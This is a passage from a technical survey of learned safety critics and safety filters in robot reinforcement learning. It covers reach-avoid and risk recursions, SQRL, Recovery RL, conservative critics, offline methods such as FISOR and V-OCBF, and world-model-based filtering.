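Some methods described as reach-avoid have no target in their equation. *TAIL-Safe* (2026), which monitors policies learned by imitation, uses Q = min{h, γQ′}, where h is a score for the current state and action. A robot that stalls still passes this test unless h drops when the robot makes no progress.

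Li and colleagues tested their method on a small drone that had to overtake another on the way to a gate while staying out of its airflow. In simulation, the learned policy succeeded from 88.9% of the states in the learned set. They then certified part of that set by calculating how far any allowed disturbance could push the drone off its planned route, and success from the certified part was 100%. On real drones, all 50 starts from the certified set succeeded, after the team excluded a few crashes caused by weak batteries or motion-capture failures, which fell outside the certificate's assumptions. The certificate needs bounds on the equations of motion, which a filter learned from images does not have.

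### The safe-arrival value

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, do without margins altogether. They argue that a critic trained on margins depends on how the designer scales and shapes them, and that this makes learning fragile. Their safe-arrival value needs only to know whether a state is in the terminal set, in the failure set or in neither:

V(s) = b(s) + γ c(s) · max over a of V(s′)

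Here b is 1 in the terminal set and 0 elsewhere, and c is 1 in states that belong to neither set and 0 elsewhere. The value is γᴺ if the best policy reaches the terminal set safely after N steps, and zero if no policy can reach it safely.

The table gives the worked example at γ = 0.9. The right-hand column applies to both the safe-arrival value and Li and colleagues' equation.

| Steps to the target | 2021 recursion, 2γᵏ − 1 | Sign-preserving values, γᵏ |
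|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 7 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| 20 | −0.76 | 0.12 |
| 50 | −0.99 | 0.005 |
| Never arrives, never fails | −1 | 0 |

For deterministic systems, Yun and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction, that the value is positive exactly where safe arrival is possible, whatever the discount, and that the best policy arrives in the fewest possible steps. By definition, the value also ranks a route that clears an obstacle by a millimetre above a wide detour that takes one step longer. This does no harm with an exact model, but it is a drawback with a learned model, which may easily be wrong by a millimetre.

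The critic only helps to train the fallback. The safety guarantee comes from the filter, which simulates the fallback from the current state while the robot is running and allows only actions after which the fallback can still return the robot safely to the terminal set. The learned fallback therefore needs no certificate of its own. If it is poorly trained, fewer states have a safe return and the filter restricts the robot more, but the guarantee still holds for any nominal policy.

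It holds only for a system that the designer already knows well. The method needs:

- deterministic equations of motion in which the control enters linearly, or a simulator that can supply derivatives,
- a differentiable formula for the safe set,
- a terminal set and controller with a proof that the system stays inside, which the team constructs around an equilibrium,
- a starting state from which the fallback can return safely, and control updates that are frequent enough.

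The results are strong within those limits. In one simulated task, a quadrotor with ten state variables had to follow a vertical loop that peaked half a metre above a ceiling it must not cross. It never crossed the ceiling in 10,000 test episodes. The learned fallback could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. Removing the filter after training reduced safety to 0%, so the nominal policy had learned to rely on the filter completely.

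In a simpler lane-keeping task, requiring a return to the terminal set also excluded only a small part of the safe set. With more time allowed for the return, the learned set covered 98.18% of the largest possible safe set on the cross-section checked. The experiments used no cameras or real robots. To use the same check with images, a designer would have to simulate the fallback inside a learned world model, and the guarantee would not cover errors in that model.

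### Random disturbances

When the same action can lead to different outcomes, safe arrival from a state may be likely but not certain. Fontanari and colleagues directly learn the probability of safe arrival under a given policy. The estimate is trained toward 1 in the target set, 0 in the failure set and the undiscounted estimate for the next state everywhere else. The resulting equation has a unique solution only if the system is certain to enter one of the two sets eventually, which is not the case for a robot that can stall forever. Discounting removes this requirement, but *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it can make the value of a slow task very small even when success is likely, and adds a factor to compensate.

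The target also gives training a fixed value besides the zero for a fall. When Fontanari and colleagues removed the target and trained only on falls by the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the estimates drifted towards zero and the critic labelled every state unsafe, although nearly 24% of the tested states were safe.

With the target restored, they used the critic as a filter for a fast Hopper policy trained without disturbances. A more careful policy took over whenever the estimated chance of success at the next state fell below 99%. Under the disturbances used to train the critic, the Hopper covered six metres without falling in an average of 97.2 out of 100 runs, compared with 90.8 without the filter. The team attributes the shortfall from the filter's 99% threshold to the fast policy visiting states unlike those in the training data.

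## Critics that estimate the probability of failure

A second family of safety critics estimates the probability of a future failure instead of the lowest future margin. These critics need only a yes-or-no signal of whether a failure occurred, so they suit the many tasks where nobody can supply a margin. For example, a camera can show that a cube has dropped out of a robot hand, but not how close it came to dropping on the runs where it stayed in the hand.

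### The risk recursion

Let c be 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and let the episode end at the first failure. The risk of taking action a in state s and then following a policy π is

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ · average of Q_risk(s′, a′)

The average covers the possible next states and the actions π might choose in them. High values of Q_risk mean danger, so a filter intervenes when Q_risk rises above a limit. With 1 − Q_risk, higher values are again safer.

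A trajectory that fails after k steps contributes γᵏ to the average, and one that never fails contributes 0. With γ = 1, the average is the probability of ever failing. With a smaller γ, again read as the chance that the episode continues after each step, the average is the probability of failing before the episode ends. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) proves this for the complementary quantity, the probability of staying safe until the episode ends, and also shows that the discounted update is a contraction.

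The risk recursion is closely related to the margin recursion. If the margin is 1 before failure and −1 at failure, the discounted safety Bellman equation reduces to V = (1 − γ) + γV′ in any state that has not failed. Substituting V = 1 − 2Q_risk gives the risk recursion, Q_risk = γQ′_risk. If both critics use the same next action, they contain the same information, and a safety value of zero corresponds to a risk of one half. The two families differ when the margin is graded, when the critics are based on different future behaviour, or when they treat chance differently.

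### How careless data exaggerate danger

Suppose a robot arm has to tilt an open bag to pass under a shelf. Once the bag is tilted, levelling it keeps the sweets in for good, while jerking it upwards spills them one step later. The training data come from a careless policy that jerks the bag 60% of the time and levels it otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the risks are:

| Situation | Risk under the careless policy | Risk under a careful policy |
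|---|---|---|
| Bag tilted, arm jerks it | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bag tilted, arm levels it | 0 | 0 |
| Bag tilted, policy chooses | 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54 | 0 |
| Arm tilts the bag | 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.49 | 0 |

A filter with a limit of 0.2 would forbid the tilt, although a careful policy would always escape failure. The figure of 0.49 is correct for the careless policy but not for a robot with a working filter. The filter would block the jerk and leave only levelling, so tilting would carry no risk.

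### SQRL: practising where falls are cheap

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues built this remedy into SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning) in *Learning to be Safe* (2020). The robot first practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. The current critic screens the policy's actions and learns from recent runs of this screened policy, rather than from the full training history, which includes the reckless first attempts. During practice, the method favours actions with an estimated risk just below the limit, because these give the most information about the boundary between safe and unsafe.

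The robot then learns the harder target task, using the critic to filter its actions. At each step, SQRL samples several actions from the policy and discards those whose estimated risk is above the limit. If all of them exceed the limit, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. SQRL has no separate fallback policy.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks:

- A point had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a long detour. It fell in during 1% of the learning episodes.
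- A four-legged robot had practised at 0.3 metres per second and had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while ordinary reinforcement learning fell about three times as often.
- A five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but ordinary reinforcement learning did the task better.

On the bridge task, the limit controlled how risky a route the point took. At 0.05 the point took the detour, and at 0.2 it went between the pits.

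The paper proves that the screened policy's discounted probability of failure never exceeds the limit. The proof rests on four assumptions, which the paper makes for the analysis but not for the experiments:

- The critic is exact for every state and action it has experienced.
- The practice data cover every state and action that occurs later.
- Any transition that can lead into failure does so with a probability above the limit.
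- Every state that has not failed offers some action with a non-zero chance of leading to another such state.

The last assumption does not fit the problem well. In a deterministic system, it means the robot can always avoid failure until failure happens, which rules out states like the tipping blocks. In a random system, it is too weak. An action that avoids failure one time in a thousand satisfies it, but if no better action exists, the robot cannot keep its risk below 5%.

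### Recovery RL: a separate policy for escaping

Resampling can find a safe action only if the task policy sometimes proposes one. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a second policy solely to minimise the estimated risk. This policy takes over whenever the risk of the task policy's proposed action exceeds the limit. The critic learns from the two policies' combined behaviour, which is how the robot will actually behave.

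Before the robot starts its task, both the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded failures. These recordings need not show the task; for the navigation tasks, they showed the robot being steered into the nearest obstacle. Once the task policy starts learning, the method stores each step in that policy's training data as if the robot had carried out the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy acted instead. Without this relabelling, the task policy hardly ever succeeded, because its training data did not link its unsafe proposals to what followed.

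The team scored each method by dividing its task successes by its failures, after adding 1 to both counts. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. It scored 3 times higher on a real surgical robot, which had to use overhead images to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. The comparison favours Recovery RL somewhat, because the team tuned the discount and the risk limit for it and reused those values for the competing methods, including SQRL.

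In a task where an arm had to pull out one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good performance, although the main experiments used 20,000. The type of recovery policy mattered more than the amount of data. A policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the motion clearly beat the earlier methods, while one that mapped states directly to actions did much worse. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

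In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure occurred. The critic had given a warning, but either it came too late or the recovery policy could not prevent the failure. The paper offers no formal guarantee. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tests recovery policies from randomised starting states, but a task policy that is still learning can bring the robot into states outside that sample, such as lying face down.

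### Conservative Safety Critics: raising the estimate on purpose

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains its critic to overestimate risk, because a critic that underestimates risk lets dangerous actions through. An added term in the training loss raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. These two effects largely cancel where the policy resembles the data, so the estimate rises mainly where the policy departs from the data. Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* that this makes the critic cautious on average but not at every state, which matters because underestimating the risk at a single state can make a filter fail.

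The risk limit changes during training:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the failure rate the designer accepts. With γ = 0.99, an accepted rate of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, the limit is only 0.0002. If the recent rate exceeds 3%, the limit turns negative and no action can pass. The method resamples up to 100 times and, if every sample exceeds the limit, takes the least risky one.

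Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability, it is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γA/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, δ limits how far one update can change the policy, and A is the largest change in expected risk that the new policy's actions cause at any state. The bound is uninformative when it exceeds 1, as it easily can. With γ = 0.99 and δ = A = 0.01, the last term alone is 14, and Δ would have to be at least 0.13 to bring the bound below 1. Another theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and assumes that χ shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of time. The total number of failures then grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much experience brings at most roughly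 ten times as many failures.

In five simulated tasks, the method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. Failures still occurred with χ set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. According to the paper, a learner whose only safety information is a failure signal also has to fail a few times.

### Newer versions

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, keep the risk recursion and the recovery policy but add an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In a single pass, their critic outputs four numbers that describe a probability distribution, which gives both the expected risk and how well the data support that estimate. Training penalises the critic for confident errors. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. This policy learns from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot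 to safety when it is close to failing. In two simulated tasks and on a real arm inserting a USB plug, the method had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based learning. Shithil and Liu state that it cannot guarantee zero violations.

Li, Tang and Azizan address robots that don't yet know which task they face. Their critic takes in the physical state and the robot's current belief about the task, because the same position can be safe under one belief and dangerous under another. Its recursion is

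Q(s, a) = (1 − c)[(1 − γ) + γ · average of max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

which is 1 minus the risk recursion, except that it assumes the safest next action instead of a given policy's action. In the bag example, this rule would give the tilt a risk of zero even with careless data, as long as the data included some levelling.

The experiments tested the method on a simulated running robot with a speed limit. In one set of tasks, the robot had to match a target speed of up to 3 while staying below 1.5, so some targets exceeded the limit. The method kept violations near zero on unseen targets, but a baseline that limited only the expected cost did not. The theory assumes exact beliefs and finitely many states, whereas the experiments used a learned encoding in place of the beliefs. Speeding is also a mild test of failure prediction, because a robot that is too fast can slow down again.

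Other recent critics change what the network predicts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps, and combines several networks, giving weight to the most pessimistic ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) deals with behaviours that last many steps, for which the probability of staying safe can be tiny. It raises the network's output to a power of 2 or 4. With a power of 4, an output of 0.1 represents a probability of 0.0001.

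### Probability or margin

A failure signal does not record how close a system came to failing. A car that clears a wall by a centimetre and one that clears it by ten metres both produce a string of zeros. If the data contain no failures, the only solution of the discounted risk recursion is zero risk everywhere. A graded margin gives the critic information at every step. For cars, this margin may come from distance sensors that are already fitted, but no such sensor exists for spills and dropped objects.

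Chen, Francis and colleagues compared the learning rules on two simple systems with known answers, using data from a random policy. They scored each critic by how reliably it ranked safe states above unsafe ones. The margin rule was nearly perfect on both systems. SQRL's rule did reasonably well for a particle that had to stay within an interval, but poorly on a version of the Dubins car. The conservative rule did worse than SQRL's on both. All three rules used the known best next action in their training targets, so poor choices of next action cannot explain the gap. However, the margin rule had more information, because it received distances while the other two received only whether a failure had occurred.

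Margin critics usually assume the safest available action will be taken next, so their threshold doesn't depend on the task policy. That independence comes from the choice of recursion rather than from using margins. The λ-Reachability critic uses margins to evaluate one existing policy, while Li, Tang and Azizan use probabilities and assume the best action.

When outcomes are random, a failure probability is easier to interpret than an average margin. An average of 0.1 can mean that the robot is certain to pass an obstacle with a margin of 0.1, or that it has a 45% chance of failing with a margin of −1 and a 55% chance of passing with a margin of 1. Margin critics can avoid this ambiguity by assuming the worst possible disturbance, but they then treat a one-in-a-million accident as if it were certain.

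The table compares the two approaches for failures that are distant, rare or both. The last column assumes a margin of 1 before failure and −1 at failure, and a disturbance bound that includes the accident.

| Situation | True chance of ever failing | Risk, γ = 0.9 | Risk, γ = 0.99 | Worst-case safety value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain failure in 7 steps | 100% | 0.48 | 0.93 | −0.86 |
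| Certain failure in 50 steps | 100% | 0.005 | 0.61 | −0.21 |
| 10% chance of failure in 50 steps, otherwise safe | 10% | 0.0005 | 0.06 | −0.21 |
| 0.1% chance of failure at every step | 100% | 0.009 | 0.09 | −0.98 |

Discounting makes the risk critic's already small failure probabilities smaller, and the estimate for a distant failure can fall below the network's error. Chen, Francis and colleagues report that SQRL originally used a discount factor γ of 0.7, which gives a failure that is certain to happen in five steps a risk of only 0.17. But Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a γ spread the estimated risk across so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* notes that without discounting, the probability of eventual failure can be 1 over much of the state space if some risk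 remains at every step.

The table's last row also shows that more than one robot in five can fail under a risk limit of 0.2. At γ = 0.99, the robot's risk stays at 0.09 until it fails, so the filter never intervenes. The robot eventually fails, after an average of 50 seconds at 20 steps per second.

A limit on expected failures also permits some failures by design. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) rejects such a limit for catastrophic failures and requires their probability to be exactly zero, as the classical safety value does. A learned margin critic cannot guarantee this either, and its score does not show how often it will be wrong. *EigenSafe* (2025) criticises learned safety critics because their scores are often not calibrated to the actual probability of staying safe. Designers who want to state a failure rate have to measure it on new runs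 with the filter on, whichever kind of critic they use.

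## Learning a safety critic from recorded data alone

For most of the critics described so far, engineers could collect more data in a simulator or by letting a robot practise. Often, though, they have only a fixed log of observations, actions and outcomes from human operators or earlier controllers, and no simulator that can reproduce an object such as a bag of sweets. Training on such a log without new trials is called offline reinforcement learning. If the critic misjudges an action that isn't in the log, no later trial will correct the error.

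### The invented escape

The target in the safety Bellman equation contains the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′. A log contains one action for each recorded state, plus a handful from similar states. The network still outputs values for all other actions, although it wasn't trained on any data for them. Some of these values are too high, and the maximum selects them.

Suppose a log contains three actions from a state in which the bag has begun to tip, with values of −0.6, −0.2 and 0.5. The network also assigns 0.9 to a quick twist of the wrist that nobody has tried. The maximum is then 0.9, and the recursion passes this value back to earlier states, capped by each state's own safety margin. If the log lacked the third action, the best recorded value would be −0.2, so the state would have no known safe action, but the value assigned to the untried twist would still make it look safe.

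A robot that learns by practising would try the twist, spill the sweets and lower its estimate of the twist's safety. With only recorded data, the robot cannot test the twist, so the error stays. The error also affects the fallback policy, because an actor trained to maximise the critic's score learns the twist and uses it when the robot is in danger.

### Restricting the maximum to recorded actions

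A strict maximum over recorded actions would avoid the invented twist, but it would depend entirely on the single best record, which may be a fluke. Expectile regression is a softer version. The τ-expectile of a set of values q is the number m for which

τ · (sum of q − m over values above m) = (1 − τ) · (sum of m − q over values below m)

*GEM* (2026), a method for choosing actions offline, derives this condition from a squared error that weights values above m by τ and values below it by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5, the expectile is the mean, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the maximum. For the tipping bag at τ = 0.9,

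0.9(0.5 − m) = 0.1[(m + 0.6) + (m + 0.2)]

which gives m = 0.37/1.1, or about 0.34. The invented action plays no part, because the loss only ever uses recorded actions.

The next table shows two ways in which an expectile can mislead.

| Recorded values | Mean | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6, −0.2 and 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| −0.4 in 49 records, 0.5 in one | −0.38 | −0.26 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
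| One action that leads to 1 or −1 with equal odds | 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 |

In the second row, an escape exists, but operators used it only one time in 50, so the 0.9-expectile is still negative. In the third row, the robot has no choice to make and fails half the time, yet the expectile counts its lucky successes as if good decisions had produced them. Raising τ helps with rare escapes but makes the critic overestimate safety more when outcomes depend on luck.

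The direction of the asymmetry also matters. *LexiSafe* (2026) uses an expectile to avoid underestimating future cost, so its value is weighted towards the worst recorded actions. In the tipping bag example, swapping the weights 0.9 and 0.1 to do this gives −0.46. This reduces the risk of overestimating safety, but it labels the state unsafe even though a third of the recorded actions there lead to safety.

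### FISOR

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, introduced the expectile into the safety recursion. Their method, FISOR, trains two networks, V and Q. In the sign convention used here, V(s) is the 0.9-expectile of Q(s, a) over recorded actions, and Q learns from the usual discounted safety target, with V(s′) in place of the maximum over next actions. Because Q averages over outcomes before V takes the expectile over actions, FISOR largely avoids the problem in the table's third row.

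FISOR then trains a policy by weighted imitation. In states with a safe value, the policy imitates recorded actions that the critic scores as safe, with more weight on those that earn a high reward. In unsafe states, it gives more weight to actions with higher safety scores, regardless of reward. The policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. It can represent several distinct good responses to the same state. At run time it generates 16 actions, and the robot takes the one the critic scores as safest. Because the policy is trained by imitation, the fallback stays close to recorded behaviour.

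Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 simulated tasks with cars, drones and walking robots. It was the only one of seven methods to stay within the cost limit on every task. FISOR is designed to aim for zero violations, but the tests allowed some. On one car-pushing task, its average cost per episode was 8.9, against a limit of 10. Staying safe also reduced performance on some tasks. With a simulated swimmer, FISOR earned a normalised reward of −0.04, whereas plain imitation of the recorded data earned 0.38.

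Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reran FISOR on a Dubins car and compared the result with a grid solution. FISOR classified no unsafe states as safe, but it rejected 5.5% of the safe ones. They attribute this caution to FISOR's zero threshold, which does not match the true boundary exactly. But discounting alone can only make this kind of value too optimistic. The expectile is a likelier cause, because it falls a little short of the best recorded action at every step and these errors accumulate. In the same study, FISOR exceeded the cost limit on one of 17 benchmark tasks, a simulated road with dense traffic.

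Later methods keep the basic design. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the same definition of a feasible state, and Jiang and colleagues use the same expectile for emergency driving.

### An expectile over outcomes

*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) drops the action values and learns one value per state. It computes the same target from each recorded next state and fits the value directly to an expectile of these targets. The learned value then serves as a control barrier function.

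On a Dubins car, the method kept 98.3% of episodes safe, compared with 95.8% for FISOR and 48.9% for plain imitation. A harder test used a boat in a river whose current is, in places, faster than the boat's top speed. The boat can't stop there, so the filter has to look ahead. The method kept 97.6% of these episodes safe, compared with 85.8% for FISOR.

An expectile over outcomes can't distinguish good actions from good luck, and the experiments show the effect. On the deterministic Dubins car, safety rose steadily with τ, from 96.5% at 0.5 to 98.3% at 0.99. On the Hopper, whose data are not strictly deterministic, τ = 0.9 gave a reward of 770 with no violations. Raising τ to 0.99 reduced the reward to 527 and led to some violations.

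Tayal and colleagues also trained a barrier using a learned model of the car's motion, and the share of safe episodes fell to 94.6%. A learned model predicts an outcome for any action, including those far from the data, so training can again rely on escapes that don't exist. Using the learned model only to correct actions at run time did much less harm. Replacing it with the true equations of motion raised the share of safe episodes only from 98.3% to 99.5%.

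### Lowering the value of unrecorded actions

A conservative critic evaluates unrecorded actions but pushes their values down. The Conservative Safety Critics described earlier do this while the robot is still practising. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) adapts the idea to a fixed log in which every state used for training is labelled safe or unsafe.

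At each safe state, the method draws random actions and uses a learned model to predict where they would lead. A penalty lowers the barrier's values at the predicted states, mainly the highest values. Other loss terms keep the barrier positive at recorded safe states and negative at recorded unsafe ones. An unfamiliar state therefore gets a low value even if it is harmless, and the filter steers the robot back to states where the recorded data give its estimates some support.

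The conservative penalty helped most with camera images. In a simulated navigation task with overhead views, a policy that imitated the whole log collided in 36% of runs. With the conservative filter, it never collided in 50 runs, but its success rate fell from 98% to 86%. With the same filter minus the penalty, it collided in 6% of runs and its success rate fell to 68%. When the filter received exact positions instead of images, it prevented all collisions with or without the penalty.

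A poor filter can be worse than no filter. Averaged over five task policies for the simulated swimmer, the normalised cost was 1.49 without a filter, 2.34 with the version that lacked the penalty, and 0.59 with the conservative filter. FISOR's cost was 0.01, but it made no progress on the task.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses a generative model to produce samples outside the log and trains its critics to be pessimistic about them. In both methods, the designer has to decide how strongly to penalise anything unfamiliar, and cannot check that choice directly from the log. Conservative losses have given weak results inside a world model, as a later section describes.

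### Treating departure from the data as failure

If a critic is unreliable outside its data, a filter can try to keep the robot inside them. The simplest version checks whether the log contains actions like the proposed one. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, show why this is not enough. Two actions can be equally common in the log, although one leads to a state where every available action is rare. The problem has the same structure as the gap between failure and unavoidable failure, and the same recursion solves it. With P(s, a) for the density of the data at a state and action, the value is

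V(s, a) = min{ log P(s, a), max over a′ of V(s′, a′) }

This is the lowest log density the system must pass through if it stays as close to the data as it can. An exact solution gives an unrecorded action a low value because the action's own density caps that value. But a trained network learns only from recorded actions, so it can still assign wrong values to unrecorded ones.

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter for camera images built on a similar principle. The method uses a log of only safe runs to train an imitation model, which estimates how likely each action is in each state. It then draws random actions at recorded states and keeps those with a low estimated likelihood. A learned model predicts the state each of these actions would lead to one step later. In training, the predicted states count as unsafe and the recorded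 states as safe.

In a simulated room with an obstacle, the barrier filter reduced the time a robot spent in collision or outside the room from 46.7% to 0.3%. In a simulated corridor with four sharp corners, where the task controller only drove straight ahead, it reduced the time in collision from 81.0% to 1.6%. A filter that checked only the likelihood of the next action reduced it to 8.8% at its strictest setting, and altered the controller's commands far more. That filter did worse even though it had the true state and the barrier filter had only images, which supports looking further ahead.

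One weakness of the method is that an unlikely action can lead to a familiar state, such as one that another run passed through. Tabbara and Sibai blame this for the method's poor results in their navigation task with exact positions, where it labelled recorded safe states as unsafe. The log must also contain no state from which failure is already unavoidable, even if the recording stops before the failure. For the room, Castañeda and colleagues could generate random runs and discard those with collisions, because the robot could stop at once. The car could not stop at once, so they drove it by hand to make sure that no run was heading for a wall. They also note that there is no guarantee the robot will stay within the data.

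### What a log has to contain

Each approach needs different records.

| Method | Information needed for each state | Runs the log should contain |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution barrier | None beyond observation and action | Safe runs only, with no doomed states |
| Conservative barrier | Safe or unsafe label | Safe and unsafe runs |
| FISOR and V-OCBF | Margin or size of the violation | Failures, and escapes that are common enough to affect the expectile |
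| Wang and Zhang's method | Whether a failure occurred | Failures, and recoveries that make up a minimum share of behaviour |

A critic learns from recorded failures where the safety margin turns negative. Without them, every recorded target is positive, and the log contains no examples from beyond the safety boundary. Failures are bad examples for the fallback policy, though, so *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses collision data to lower the value estimates but never as actions to imitate.

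Near misses help locate the boundary between safe and unsafe states much more than hours of smooth driving on an empty street do. Jiang and colleagues therefore weight each sample by roughly one over the magnitude of its value, so that states with values close to zero count most.

Recoveries are the hardest data to obtain, because careful operators rarely get into trouble and careless ones who do rarely recover. FISOR's results show how much recoveries matter. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of the training that teaches the policy what to do in unsafe states, the normalised cost on one car-navigation task rose from 0.33 to 5.46. Kang and colleagues describe a system that spirals outwards unless a controller pushes it back. The system can stay in most of the region where the data is densest if the log comes from a stabilising controller, but in only a tiny part of that region if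 the log contains mostly small random actions.

Engineers can record recoveries on purpose. Shithil and Liu collected 150 demonstrations for each simulated task and 200 for the real arm to train the recovery policy described in the previous section. Part of the training loss keeps the policy's actions close to the demonstrated ones. Recorded data can also supplement simulation. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) trains a filter in simulation, then adjusts it offline with 157 recorded runs of the real robot.

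The content of the log seems to matter more than its size, at least on simple benchmarks. Wang and Zhang got similar results on three tasks when they trained their safety networks on a quarter of the data. Zheng and colleagues warn, however, that FISOR may perform worse when data are scarce.

### States from which nobody recovered

If every recorded run through a certain state ended in failure, the state may be unsafe, or the operators may never have tried the right response. A state is unsafe when every possible action from it leads to failure, and a log samples only some of those actions. If 30 independent runs from the same state all fail, an engineer can be 95% confident that the recorded way of acting succeeds less than about 10% of the time, but this bound doesn't apply to other ways of acting, which may work better.

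The recursion can sometimes find a recovery that no single run contains. One run may go from a tilted bag to a half-levelled one and then spill, while another starts half-levelled and ends safely. Joining the two runs shows that the tilted bag was recoverable, but only if both half-levelled bags were in the same state. Two camera images can look identical while the sweets inside the wrapper lie in different places, and then the recursion has again found a recovery that doesn't exist.

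Wang and Zhang determine which safe states can be identified from recorded data. Their method starts with all states that have not failed. In round k, it keeps a state if enough of the actions recorded there lead to a state kept in round k − 1, so the set shrinks towards the states from which the system can stay safe forever. The targets are always 0 or 1, so they don't fade with distance as discounted values do.

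Their theorem covers systems without randomness. Take a set of safe states in which, at every state, recorded behaviour stays in the set with probability at least α. The method keeps the whole set, and in the limit keeps no unsafe state, if

ε₊ < p ≤ α − ε₋

where p is the minimum share of successful actions that the designer requires, and ε₊ and ε₋ are the most by which the network over- or underestimates that share. The experiments used p = 0.1. If the network can be off by 0.05 in either direction, operators must have taken an action that stays in the set at least 15% of the time, at every state in it. The theorem does not promise to find rarer recoveries.

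Wrong exclusions also spread, because once the method drops a recoverable state, the states leading to it lose a recorded way to safety and may be dropped in the next round. A state kept by mistake can still be dropped later. To limit this spread, Wang and Zhang always keep a recorded state in round k if at least k safe steps followed it in the log. On the Dubins car, the method rejected 0.6% of safe states and passed 0.4% of unsafe ones. The log suited the problem well because it deliberately included the sharpest possible turns, which a car needs to avoid an obstacle at the last moment.

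Medical researchers face the same question but cannot record more attempts. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. They define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever the treatment. One critic estimates the lowest achievable probability of death, and a second, trained separately, estimates the highest achievable probability of recovery. The method flags a dead-end only when both critics agree. They note that deep reinforcement learning often overestimates values, which makes the method miss dead-ends.

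"Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments" argues that recorded data can support advice against a treatment even when it can't identify the best one, since records of bad outcomes after that treatment may be enough. It estimates that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chance of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. Because the data was already recorded, nobody could check these estimates by giving the same patients different treatments.

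A safety filter can reasonably treat a state without a recorded recovery as unsafe, because it then intervenes before the robot gets there. If the robot ends up there anyway, the fallback policy has no successful example to follow. An engineer who needs to know whether recovery is possible has to put the robot in that state, preferably with an empty or inexpensive bag, and have a skilled operator attempt it.

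## Running the safety computation inside a world model

A world model trained on a log of recorded runs can predict what would have happened if the operator had levelled the bag instead of lifting it, which isn't in the log itself. A fallback policy can therefore learn recoveries inside the model, without spilling any real sweets. The filter that Nakamura and colleagues built for the open bag works this way and needs no demonstrations of recoveries, but everything it learns about safety depends on the model's predictions.

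### LS3, a forerunner tied to one task

*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) had already used latent states to keep robots safe while they learned a task from camera images. The method compresses each image into 32 numbers and learns how these numbers change when the robot acts. One classifier recognises constraint violations, and another recognises the safe set, defined as the states from which the robot has completed the task before. A robot in such a state should be able to stay safe by finishing the task as it did last time.

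At each step, a planner samples many short action sequences and runs them through the learned model. It keeps those that probably violate no constraint and probably end in the safe set, then chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. The robot carries out the first action of that sequence, and the planner starts again. Each new success enlarges the safe set, so the robot can gradually explore further.

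The safe-set classifier f learns from the target

max{ success, γ · f(next state) }

where success is 1 for states in successful runs and 0 for all others. A state from a failed run can therefore still score highly if it led to a state from which other runs succeeded. The target follows the recorded next state and contains no maximum over actions, so it reflects what earlier runs did, whereas the safety value reflects the best the robot could do.

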